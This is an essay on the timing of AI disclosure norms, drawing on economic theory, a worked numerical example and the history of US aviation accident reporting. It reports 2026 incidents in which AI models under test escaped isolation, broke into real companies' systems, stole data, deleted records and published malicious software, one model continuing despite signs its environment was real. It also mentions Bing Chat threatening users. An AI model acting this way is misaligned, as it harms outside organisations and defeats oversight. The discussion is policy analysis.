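# Setting AI transparency norms early: the arguments, and the record of other technologies

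## What a disclosure norm is, and what counts as early

A disclosure norm is a shared expectation, voluntary or legal, about what frontier developers tell others, when, and to whom. These developers, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They know far more about the dangers of those models than outsiders do, because they run most of the tests and keep the logs. Should the public expect them to publish their test results, risk estimates and incidents now, before a failure could be catastrophic, or wait until someone knows which of those disclosures are worth having? Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, that governments may entrench ineffective policies by moving too soon or leave people exposed to serious risks by waiting.

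A 2026 case illustrates the definition. In May, during a hacking test, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies. Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test, says it told the developers concerned in late July, and Google says its team contacted the three companies. The public heard nothing until The Wall Street Journal ran the story in September, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google kept quiet on the grounds that its safety measures had worked, since the model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. That reason is weak if outsiders learn most from accidents that stopped halfway, but no common rule required Google to tell the public.

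### How much force a norm has

Some norms are harder to abandon than others, and habit is the weakest kind. Until September 2026, OpenAI published its findings about misalignment (models doing things their developers did not intend) largely when it chose. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company itself described these disclosures as "ad hoc" and often waited until it had several cases to report together, or added them to the documents for a new model. Outsiders could not call a report late because there were no deadlines.

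A public commitment is a promise that others can hold a company to. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises a White House accord that the heads of six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee it all. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It is mostly about checking, and the reports it describes go to a committee of the company's own board rather than to the public.

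A professional standard goes further because a whole field shares it, and members who ignore it lose standing with their peers, as an auditor would for making up their own accounting rules. AI has no such standard for misalignment yet. When OpenAI published a voluntary reporting framework on 16 September 2026, it wrote that there was "no industry-wide framework with explicit standards" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*) and said it hoped its own would be a first step.

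Contracts are binding, but only on the parties to them. Anthropic has signed one with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of Anthropic's 2026 incidents. The contract initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

The strongest disclosure norms are statutes, such as California's 2025 law on frontier AI and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called for legislation of this kind, partly because developers could otherwise withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models grew more powerful. It also warned against rigid government standards, because methods of testing models go out of date within months. These two concerns account for most of the dispute about timing.

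### What developers publish

Five kinds of document come up again and again.

- A system card (some developers say "model card") is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests, limits and safeguards. Anthropic's card for its model Claude Mythos 5, for example, covers CyberGym and ExploitBench, two tests of how well a model finds unknown security holes.
- A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the company lists the evidence it draws on when it assesses a danger, including model tests, outside research, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents.
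- A risk report is a developer's written estimate of how much danger its current models pose, with the evidence. A system card might give a model's score on a hacking test. In a risk report the developer has to go on and estimate how likely real damage is, given that score and the safeguards around the model.
- A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a hacking test, the main claim might be that the model cannot reach any real computer, and the support for it might be a check of every network path out of the test machine.
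- An incident report is an account of a failure or near miss, which a developer sends to a regulator or makes public. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is one. It covers what each model did, when the company found out (24 July), when it notified the affected organisations (27 July) and what it would change, and it came out on 30 July.

A disclosure norm needs a trigger, the event that makes a disclosure due, and the choice of trigger can matter as much as the content. For a system card, the trigger is a model's release. But the model mainly responsible for OpenAI's worst incident of 2026 was an internal research model that the company never intended to release, and one of the models in Anthropic's July report was also internal. If release is the only trigger, no card is due for a model that is never released, whatever it does in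 the laboratory.

Triggers based on a list of events also have gaps. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. Its agents (models that act on their own over many steps) later filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this incident doesn't clearly fit either category.

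### Three meanings of "early"

People who want norms "early" can mean at least three things. They may want to act before the first serious harm, while a norm might still help prevent it; before mass use, while a change would disturb few people; or before companies have settled habits and interests to defend, while no compliance department or share price depends on existing practices.

A disclosure rule can be late relative to harm but early relative to use. In March 2018, a test car that Uber was running in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Hardly anyone had yet ridden in a driverless car. If a state had written a reporting rule the following week, the rule would have come after a death but very early in the technology's use.

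### Where AI stands in December 2026

If "early" means before mass use, a norm adopted now is late, because more than a billion people already use AI. But the number of users is a weak guide to the stakes. The stakes are different when a power company hands over its controls to AI than when a billion people ask a chatbot for help with their letters.

Whether disclosure habits have settled depends on the type of document. System cards and safety frameworks are well established. By July 2025, Anthropic could name Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as already having something like the framework it wanted the law to require. Incident reporting is much newer. OpenAI's scheme dates from September 2026, and Anthropic said that month that it was setting up a regular process, with criteria for what it reports and when.

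AI companies already have interests to defend. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market when it let METR examine internal data on how fast its research was moving, and it redacted a good deal of the resulting analysis. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said this was because the material was commercially sensitive and because it might show rivals how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The second reason may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it without seeing the redacted material.

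The remaining question is harm, and the evidence on it changed in 2026. In July, OpenAI models under test got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins. A fourth turned up in August while staff were gathering transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

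*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, gave a fuller account. All four cases arose in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names were similar, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

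The September account also corrected the July one. In July, Anthropic had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as a simulation in their written reasoning. Its researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the behaviour misaligned and attributes its earlier overconfidence partly to wanting to disclose quickly. This is a drawback of speed, although the quick report gave outsiders something to compare with the later one.

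Anthropic also admitted that its testing before release had not detected misalignment this severe. This may matter more for disclosure norms, because even a system card that reported everything Anthropic knew would have omitted the problem.

Other developers had similar trouble. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports that Irregular traced Meta's case to the same fault in the test environment as Anthropic's. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) covers an intrusion into a government data portal during the training of an internal OpenAI model. The agency that runs the portal heard about it some three months later. The way each case became public varied a good deal:

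| Developer | What its models entered | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An Australian Medicare data portal, in June | Australia's prime minister disclosed it at the United Nations in September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, in July | Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
| Anthropic | Outside organisations' systems, in four incidents, the earliest in January | Anthropic reported three on 30 July and the fourth in September |
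| Meta | An unnamed company's systems | The Information broke the story; Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
| Google | Three companies' systems, in May | The Wall Street Journal broke the story; Google confirmed it on 18 September |

In four of the five rows, someone other than the developer told the public first. Anthropic was the only developer to do so itself. A faulty test environment was not always to blame. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

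AI has probably passed its first serious harm but not its first catastrophe, so whether it is still early depends on which of the two marks the cutoff. In the test incidents, real organisations lost credentials and data to systems they had never agreed to help test, and Anthropic itself calls its incidents serious. People have also deliberately used models for crime. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic said in November 2025 it had thwarted the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. As the companies describe them, however, none of the test incidents killed anyone or did damage that a competent security team could not repair.

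Arguments for early norms often say to set them "while stakes are low". This could mean that little can go wrong at present, which is hard to maintain after the summer of 2026. Or it could mean only that less can go wrong now than later, which is much easier to believe, given that OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The weaker reading is still a reason to hurry, but it doesn't support the idea that a badly designed norm would do little harm while people work out how to fix it.

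No experiment can compare regulating AI early with regulating it late, so most of the evidence is indirect: theory about acting under uncertainty, the histories of aviation, medicines and software, statistical studies of disclosure rules in other fields, and research on how weak practices become hard to change. The most direct evidence is what AI developers have published and what the first laws require of them, but it covers only a few years.

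## The theoretical case for acting early and for waiting

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the timing problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars fairly easily, but nobody could have predicted how they would affect the air. Today anyone can measure the pollution, but changing cars also means changing fuel supplies, roads and where people live. Collingridge called this growing dependence on a technology "entrenchment".

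Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to help much. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, so that mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply, do little damage in the meantime, and cost little to fix. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe the practical advice that follows from this. Decision-makers should keep several options open and prefer systems that still work tolerably after a wrong choice. If nobody knows what a correction would cost, they should pick an option with low fixed costs. Collingridge accepted that this flexibility is usually expensive.

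Some disclosure rules are easier to correct than others. Suppose a law gives developers fifteen days to report a break-in by one of their models. If that proves too short, a regulator can change the number. But suppose the law names a particular hacking test, and companies hire staff to run it, insurers set premiums by it and newspapers rank models by it. Replacing the test would disrupt all of them, even if everyone agreed it was a poor one.

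Croy doubts that anyone can tell early on how much effort to put into keeping a technology correctable. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have judged the value of a system for monitoring it either. This is a good objection if people start out in complete ignorance, but they seldom do. As Croy points out, someone launching an electric car in 1990 could foresee far more than a carmaker in 1908.

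*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, also finds the dilemma overstated, because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new factory process, for example, may emit well-known pollutants. Governments have managed such risks fairly well, but have had more trouble with newly discovered causes of harm and with broad, ill-defined capabilities.

AI poses both sorts of risk. When a model breaks into a company's server, security teams already know to ask which credentials it used, which data it took, and how long it was inside. Nobody has an equally good checklist for a model that ignores signs that its surroundings are real. Ignorance is therefore a weaker excuse for delaying a rule on break-ins than for delaying one on how to measure a model's motives.

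### Early choices that stick

Path dependence is the tendency of an early choice to persist because people build later choices on it. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the idea famous with the history of the typewriter keyboard. Around 1870, Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. By the start of the 1880s, there were only about 5,000 machines with the resulting layout in the United States, and rival designs soon eliminated the jamming problem. QWERTY still became the standard by the middle of the 1890s. Touch typing had arrived in the late 1880s, and its inventors had adapted it to QWERTY machines. Offices bought these machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it.

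David found three conditions behind this result. A typewriter was of little use without a typist trained on its layout. Each new QWERTY user made the layout a better choice for the next one. And retraining typists was expensive, whereas manufacturers could move the keys cheaply.

The mathematics resembles a lottery in which each draw changes the odds of the next. An urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from one-half to two-thirds. In versions where the leading colour has a strong enough advantage, one colour ends up filling practically the whole urn, and luck in the early draws determines which.

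The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a process like this could leave everyone worse off. In his model, which Puffert sets out in *Path Dependence*, technique A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technique B is worth 4. Both become more valuable as more people adopt them, but B's value rises three times as fast. Each newcomer chooses A because it is worth more at the time, so nobody adopts B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number. Disclosure formats could develop the same way. A company's own template is convenient from the first day, while a shared one is clumsy until most developers use it and outsiders can compare the results.

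Rules and habits can persist in much the same way as machines. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organisation's information channels and codes to durable equipment. People put effort into learning these channels and codes and fit other rules around them, which makes it hard to replace one piece at a time. The US Federal Reserve still has twelve regional banks partly because of who influenced the 1913 law that created it.

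The argument for early norms is that the public should press for good ones now, because early practices tend to persist and AI developers are already settling their disclosure practices, whether or not anyone sets a norm. Good practices are also easier to establish before people have built on bad ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, takes a similar view of early policy choices and cites the internet's early design as a precedent.

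Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists, think bad choices persist less often than this suggests. Anyone who foresees that B is better can make money by steering people towards it, for instance by selling it below cost until it catches on. They also found the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak keyboard dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage over QWERTY at six per cent at most. Puffert replies that people often cannot see which option will turn out better until after they have committed. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is also weaker for disclosure, because nobody owns a reporting format and so nobody earns anything by subsidising a better one. Developers could still agree on a common format, but somebody would have to organise it.

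David (2000), the economist who made QWERTY famous, argued in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that where early choices stick, governments should try to keep options open for longer than markets would, and should improve the information available before anyone commits. On this view, the stickiness of norms is a reason to wait before setting them.

The disagreement is over whether waiting keeps options open. David had in mind a government that delays a market's commitment to one standard. A legislature that does nothing about AI disclosure doesn't delay developers, who continue to choose the formats. Waiting in David's sense would require action, such as asking companies to try several formats and compare them.

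### Interests and practice

Another argument for acting early is that AI companies will resist a disclosure rule less now than later. The argument assumes that companies fight hardest against rules that threaten something they already have, and that AI companies will have more to protect each year. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, regulators usually arrive after a technology has spread and acquired economic and political interests committed to its growth. AI companies already have such interests, so the argument depends on their resistance growing.

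Even that may be wrong. The same article observes that people who want to control a familiar risk often fail in their first attempt or two and then succeed. As an industry grows, so does the damage, which makes the need for action easier to show. Meanwhile, engineers find cheaper ways to reduce the damage. Americans did clean up their cars, though only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. This is a point in favour of patience, but the article counts eventual control as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible, which is the condition most in doubt for AI.

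Another argument for acting early is that developers need practice. Estimating the danger from a model is a skill that people improve by trying and being corrected, and their errors do less harm while models can do less damage. Developers should therefore start before anyone has to rely on the results, as Anthropic did when it wrote a pilot risk report. The company's correction, in September 2026, of its first account of the break-ins gives this argument some support, because it is better to learn how such a misjudgement happens when the harm is stolen credentials than when it is a blackout.

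But staff who write a report every quarter may only be learning which phrases keep readers from objecting. If reporting codes are as durable as David thought, a company can get used to a bad one and be reluctant to give it up. Practice helps when someone outside the company can check the reports and send them back for revision, so this argument supports early outside review more strongly than early reporting alone.

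### Disclosure as the source of evidence

People who prefer to wait usually want evidence first. When Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, a technology investor, argued the same year for relying on existing regulation until people understood what risks AI poses beyond those of ordinary computers.

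*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) discusses both statements and argues that governments should require disclosure first, without waiting for evidence about what goes wrong. Good rules need that evidence, but developers hold most of it, and publishing it is often against their interests. Governments that wait for it before requiring disclosure may therefore wait indefinitely.

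Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant launched in February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its causes. Other developers might have learned from the technical and organisational choices behind it, but Microsoft had no commercial reason to describe them. A clean record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke up in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

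Casper and colleagues also recall how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. This history is a reason to look at who is asking for delay, but it does not show how strong the evidence on a particular AI risk is. Some of those who want more evidence also have no commercial interest in delay.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, which held that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Bommasani later became a lead writer of the California report, which recommends policies designed to generate evidence and counts simulations and historical cases, as well as observed harms, as grounds for action. A government can consistently demand strong proof before banning a type of model and accept weak proof for a duty to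 report incidents, because the duty commits it to much less.

The disclosures may not be informative. A developer that chooses its own tests also chooses what its reports can reveal, and Anthropic's pre-release testing missed the worst behaviour of 2026. Regulators could even become less curious if a rule produces hundreds of pages of reassuring scores. The evidence argument is therefore strongest for disclosures that a company cannot easily shape in advance, such as the date, cause and victims of an incident.

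### Why silence does not give companies away

Economists have a well-known argument that companies can be expected to disclose useful information even without a rule requiring it. Several economists developed the argument around 1980, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the most cited versions in 1981.

Suppose sellers' products vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and each seller can prove its own score at no cost. If a seller publishes nothing, buyers assume its quality is average and offer 50. Every seller above 50 then does better by publishing its score. Buyers realise that the silent sellers all score below 50, so they offer 25, and everyone above 25 publishes. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats until only the worst seller gains nothing by publishing.

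Real industries behave differently. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association opposed a Los Angeles County rule that made restaurants display their hygiene grades, which is hard to explain if all but the dirtiest had reason to display them anyway. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of this research, make the failure of unravelling one of their main theoretical questions. The argument rests on several assumptions, and each of them is doubtful for AI:

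- Disclosure costs nothing. If it costs 10 in the example above, sellers below 20 stay silent for good. AI developers may also give away trade secrets or help attackers, and outsiders cannot see how large these costs are. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that when such costs vary at random, full disclosure is a fragile outcome wherever partial disclosure is also possible.
- Everyone knows that the seller knows. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers with bad news can hide among sellers with no news. If half the sellers in the example have never tested their product, those who know that theirs scores below about 41 keep quiet. An AI developer that has not looked for a problem seems the same, from outside, as one that found it and said nothing.
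- Buyers can check what sellers publish, and quality runs along one scale. Neither holds for a system card that covers dozens of tests. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) warns that developers can choose which benchmark results to show, and that hiding the rest is profitable without enforceable rules.
- The people who bear the risk are the ones who buy. Hugging Face lost credentials to another company's models during a test, and it could hardly have protected itself by being a more careful customer.

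The last of these probably matters most. Even perfectly informed customers would only push a developer to disclose what affects them. They care whether a model writes good code and keeps their data private, but may not care much whether it broke into a stranger's server during training. Google's silence about its three break-ins is what we would expect in such a market.

This removes one argument against a legal requirement, namely that companies would already have published the information if it were worth having. It does not prove that a requirement would work better.

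### Reasons to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the classic case for keeping options open. Suppose a government could build a dam that would permanently destroy a valley. If it waits a year, it can still build, and it will know more about what the valley is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a planner who does not mind taking risks should therefore build only if the dam's benefits, on today's estimates, exceed its costs by some margin. That margin is the value of the option to decide later. A rule that is hard to repeal resembles the dam, so a legislature unsure of what to require may do better to wait.

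Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Nobody can later investigate an incident for which the company kept no logs. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies to whichever choice is harder to undo, and a temporary duty to keep and report records is easier to undo than a gap in the records. David adds that the value of waiting depends on how fast useful information arrives. If most of that information would come from disclosure, waiting delays it.

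A more practical worry is not knowing what to measure. Genus and Stirling cite Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure. The field had few other experts who could correct him. An early AI rule could similarly make one laboratory's preferred test the definition of safety for everyone. The best reply is that a law can first require developers to report which tests they ran, what happened and who checked, without declaring any score safe. That reduces the danger but does not remove it, since someone still has to decide which facts to collect.

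Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance takes two full-time employees, that is a tenth of the workforce at a company of twenty but a negligible share at a developer with several thousand staff. Large developers may welcome a requirement that burdens their rivals more. The usual remedy is to exempt small companies using a threshold, such as the computing power used in training or the number of users. Bommasani and colleagues accept thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and advise governments to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its level. A threshold based on computing power would gradually miss dangerous models as developers learned to train them with less of it.

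Disclosure requirements also face a constitutional objection in the United States, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court gave states fairly wide room to require factual, uncontroversial statements in advertising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. The judges thought this compelled companies to express opinions on contested subjects.

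A requirement to report incidents is probably easier to defend under this law than a requirement to report risks, because an incident report mostly contains dates and events. A company that must say how likely its model is to cause a disaster could argue that the state is forcing it to give an opinion about its own product. Drafting can help, for example by requiring a developer to publish whatever estimate it already uses internally. Even so, courts are most likely to question the disclosures that depend most on a developer's judgement.

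Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give a broader reason for calm in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a "normal" technology, meaning one as important as electricity and about as slow to change the world. Electric power took nearly forty years to raise measured productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. Surveys found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Hospitals and other high-risk users adopt it more slowly still, partly because of regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect governments to have time to regulate dangerous uses as they appear, as they did after the "flash crash" of 2010, when new rules introduced circuit breakers to halt runaway trading.

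This is a serious account of how AI enters hospitals and power stations, and faster progress in the laboratory does not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor are less persuasive when they argue that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing and training. A hospital's caution about new software does not protect a company from a break-in caused by a misconfigured test. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice also supports disclosure more than their forecast might suggest. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right, and they object mainly to drastic restrictions. A modest reporting duty would reduce uncertainty whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

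### A worked example

Invented numbers make it easier to see what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there are two periods, and the stakes are ten times higher in the second. A norm adopted early has a 60 per cent chance of having the right content. If it does, it is worth 10 in period one and 100 in period two. If it doesn't, it is worth 2 in period one and 20 in period two. People who wait get nothing in period one, but by period two they know the right content and adopt it with probability *q*. A third option is to adopt a norm early and, if it proves wrong, correct it before period two, which subtracts 30 from the total value.

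| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early norm, fixed | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 | 74.8 |
| Early norm, revisable | 6.8 | 100 − 0.4 × 30 = 88 | 94.8 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 × *q* | 100*q* |

Waiting beats the fixed norm if *q*, the probability that a legislature will act when the time comes, is above 0.748. It beats the revisable norm only if *q* is above 0.948, which is near certainty.

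Revisability also makes the initial guess matter less. If the chance of choosing the right content falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the fixed norm drops from 74.8 to 48.4, while the revisable one drops only from 94.8 to 83.4. This illustrates Collingridge's advice that people who expect to be wrong should give something up to make their mistakes easier to correct. But if a correction would subtract more than 80, it is better to keep the bad norm.

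The example omits several things, and they do not all favour the same side. In the example, a wrong norm is never worse than no norm, but in practice a misleading report could reassure people who ought to worry. If a wrong norm did 20 units of harm in period two instead of 20 units of good, the fixed norm would be worth only 58.8, and waiting would be better at any *q* above 0.588.

On the other hand, the example assumes that people who wait always learn the right answer, which unduly favours waiting if most of the evidence comes from disclosure. If they learned nothing while waiting and still had a 60 per cent chance of being right, waiting would be worth at most 68, less than even the fixed norm.

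The tenfold rise in stakes is also an assumption. If period one mattered half as much as period two, an early norm would yield 34 in that period, not 6.8. Even the fixed version would then total 102, and no value of *q* would make waiting better. Anyone who thinks the incidents of 2026 already put AI in its high-stakes period should assign the early norm a higher value than the one in the table.

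The revisions in the example all improve the norm, but a company can also revise a norm to weaken it. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines whether twelve developers disclose changes to the safety frameworks they published after a 2024 international summit in Seoul. It suggests that some changes go unannounced because the people who write the list of changes record the ones they intended and overlook others. Outsiders cannot object to a change they miss, whatever its cause, so a revisable norm needs a rule about announcing revisions.

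The example also assumes that legislatures may fail to adopt a norm later but will always correct one that needs it. If a needed correction instead happens with probability *r*, the revisable norm is worth 74.8 + 20*r*, which is no better than the fixed norm when *r* is zero. A government too slow or divided to adopt a good rule later may also be too slow or divided to repair a bad one, so advocates of early action who assume a low *q* and a high *r* need to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a law can include a date for its own review or expiry, whereas nothing forces a legislature to take up a subject it has never addressed.

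## Aviation: accident findings, from guarded to shared

American aviation is a good test of the case for early norms, because Congress wrote a disclosure rule early in the history of flying and officials soon stopped following it. The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the Secretary of Commerce to investigate, record and make public the causes of civil flying accidents. The rule came 18 years after the first death in an aeroplane accident, but very early in the growth of air travel, as US airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers in 1926.

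Parts of the industry wanted the law. According to *A Historical Perspective*, an official history, aviation's leaders pressed President Coolidge for it because they thought aeroplanes would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. This fits the argument that companies resist rules less while they have little to protect. However, they did not support having their crashes explained in public.

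### Counting crashes instead of explaining them

Johnson (2000), in *The "Rock"*, reconstructs what happened next from newspapers and the Congressional Record. William MacCracken, who ran aviation policy at the Commerce Department, at first released detailed accident reports. Pilots, manufacturers and airlines protested, and the department switched to half-yearly statistics, which gave a percentage for each type of cause, such as engine failure, but did not explain why any particular plane had crashed.

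The wording of the law made it easier to withhold accident reports. Congress had told the Secretary to "foster air commerce" and listed the publication of accident causes as one way to do it, alongside encouraging new airports. An official who thought a report would frighten passengers away could justify withholding it as serving the law's purpose. In January 1930, after a fatal crash near Kansas City, a department inspector let airline workers destroy the wreckage, explaining, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public."

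The department also had better arguments for keeping its findings secret. Families could use them as evidence in lawsuits. Another agency published its reports on railway accidents, but Congress had barred their use as evidence. The department could not compel anyone to testify, and MacCracken thought witnesses would stop giving frank opinions if they expected to read them in a newspaper. Senator Hiram Bingham gave the example of a crash that had baffled the inspector until a friend of the dead pilot admitted in confidence that the two of them had been drinking. The department could still act on findings it kept secret. After a crash in California killed sixteen people, it told pilots of passenger planes to land whenever they were forced below 500 feet.

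But the secrecy was selective. The Secretary of Commerce conceded to a Senate committee that he had told an airline the cause of its accident, while the victims' families, who might have sued, were told nothing. If the department had only wanted to protect frank witnesses, it could have released its findings without their names.

Senator Sam Bratton of New Mexico, where a fatal airline crash had occurred in September 1929, accused the department of breaking the law. In February 1930 the Attorney General ruled that the statistics substantially complied with the act. He could rule this way because Congress had never specified the form of publication. The Senate then voted 42 to 23 to demand the causes of every recorded accident since May 1926. The Department of Commerce replied nine months later with the 259-page *Aircraft accidents* (1931).

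By then the public had lost interest, partly because 1930 was a safer year. The death of Knute Rockne, the most famous football coach in the country, revived the subject. He was one of eight people on an airliner that crashed in Kansas on 31 March 1931. Within three days the department announced that ice had probably broken a propeller. Five days later it withdrew this explanation because searchers had found the propeller buried under the engine. It suggested instead that ice had disabled the pilot's instruments. In May it grounded planes of that type over doubts about their wooden wings. Publishing quickly meant publishing mistakes, as Anthropic found in 2026, but it also let everyone see the department correct them.

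Johnson credits the press with forcing the change. That is plausible, but a study based largely on newspapers is likely to find that newspapers mattered, and Congress took another three years to change the law.

### The bargain of 1934

In June 1934 Congress passed *An Act To amend the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. It allowed the Commerce Department to hold public hearings, summon witnesses and require people to preserve evidence. The department had to publish a statement of the probable cause when an accident caused death or serious injury, and could choose whether to publish one for lesser accidents. In exchange, nobody could use the statement or the investigators' report in a lawsuit arising from the accident.

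Families lost a piece of evidence, but the public got an explanation that the department no longer had a legal reason to withhold. Bingham had proposed nearly the same bargain in October 1929, and the Senate had passed over his bill in June 1930. Congress therefore had a workable answer within weeks of the first serious debate and waited more than four years to adopt it, though people who want to wait before setting a norm often expect to use the time to learn what it should contain.

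By the time the amendment passed, the department's secrecy had been mistaken for a legal requirement. TIME reported that the old act had forbidden the department to publish its findings, when the act had in fact required publication.

The first big test came on 6 May 1935, when a TWA airliner short of fuel crashed in fog in Missouri, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. TIME's *Transport* (1935) describes an inquiry that would have been unthinkable five years earlier, with 59 witnesses and 907 pages of testimony. The department's published report mainly blamed the weather and bad forecasts by government and company meteorologists. It also accused TWA of five "inexcusable violations" of the rules, for which the airline faced a fine of up to $2,500.

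Publishing the findings left open the question of who should investigate. The Commerce Department ran the airways and their radio beacons, so it was judging an accident in which its own equipment might have been at fault. A Senate committee later concluded that the equipment had been at fault. In the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, Congress moved aviation to a new agency and gave accident investigation to a separate three-member Air Safety Board. The board published its findings on individual crashes, such as that of a United Air Lines plane lost off the California coast in November 1938.

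The board lasted less than two years before President Roosevelt abolished it in 1940 and gave its work to the body that also regulated airlines' routes and fares. So a norm that is open to revision can lose its best feature, even after legislators have learned from experience why they need it.

Investigators regained their independence slowly. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The collision led to the creation of the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US safety regulator, according to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*. In 1967 Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate accidents, but left it inside the transport department until 1975. *Divided by Design* (Woolard, 2026), a history thesis, argues that lasting gains in safety required separating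 the regulator from the investigator. The separation probably helped, but jets were replacing propeller planes and radar was spreading at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Rules across borders

On 11 April 1951, the ICAO Council, the governing body of the United Nations' civil aviation agency, adopted international standards for accident inquiries as Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention. The Council did not wait for a particular disaster before acting. Governments needed the standards because a plane built in one country may belong to an airline from a second and crash in a third.

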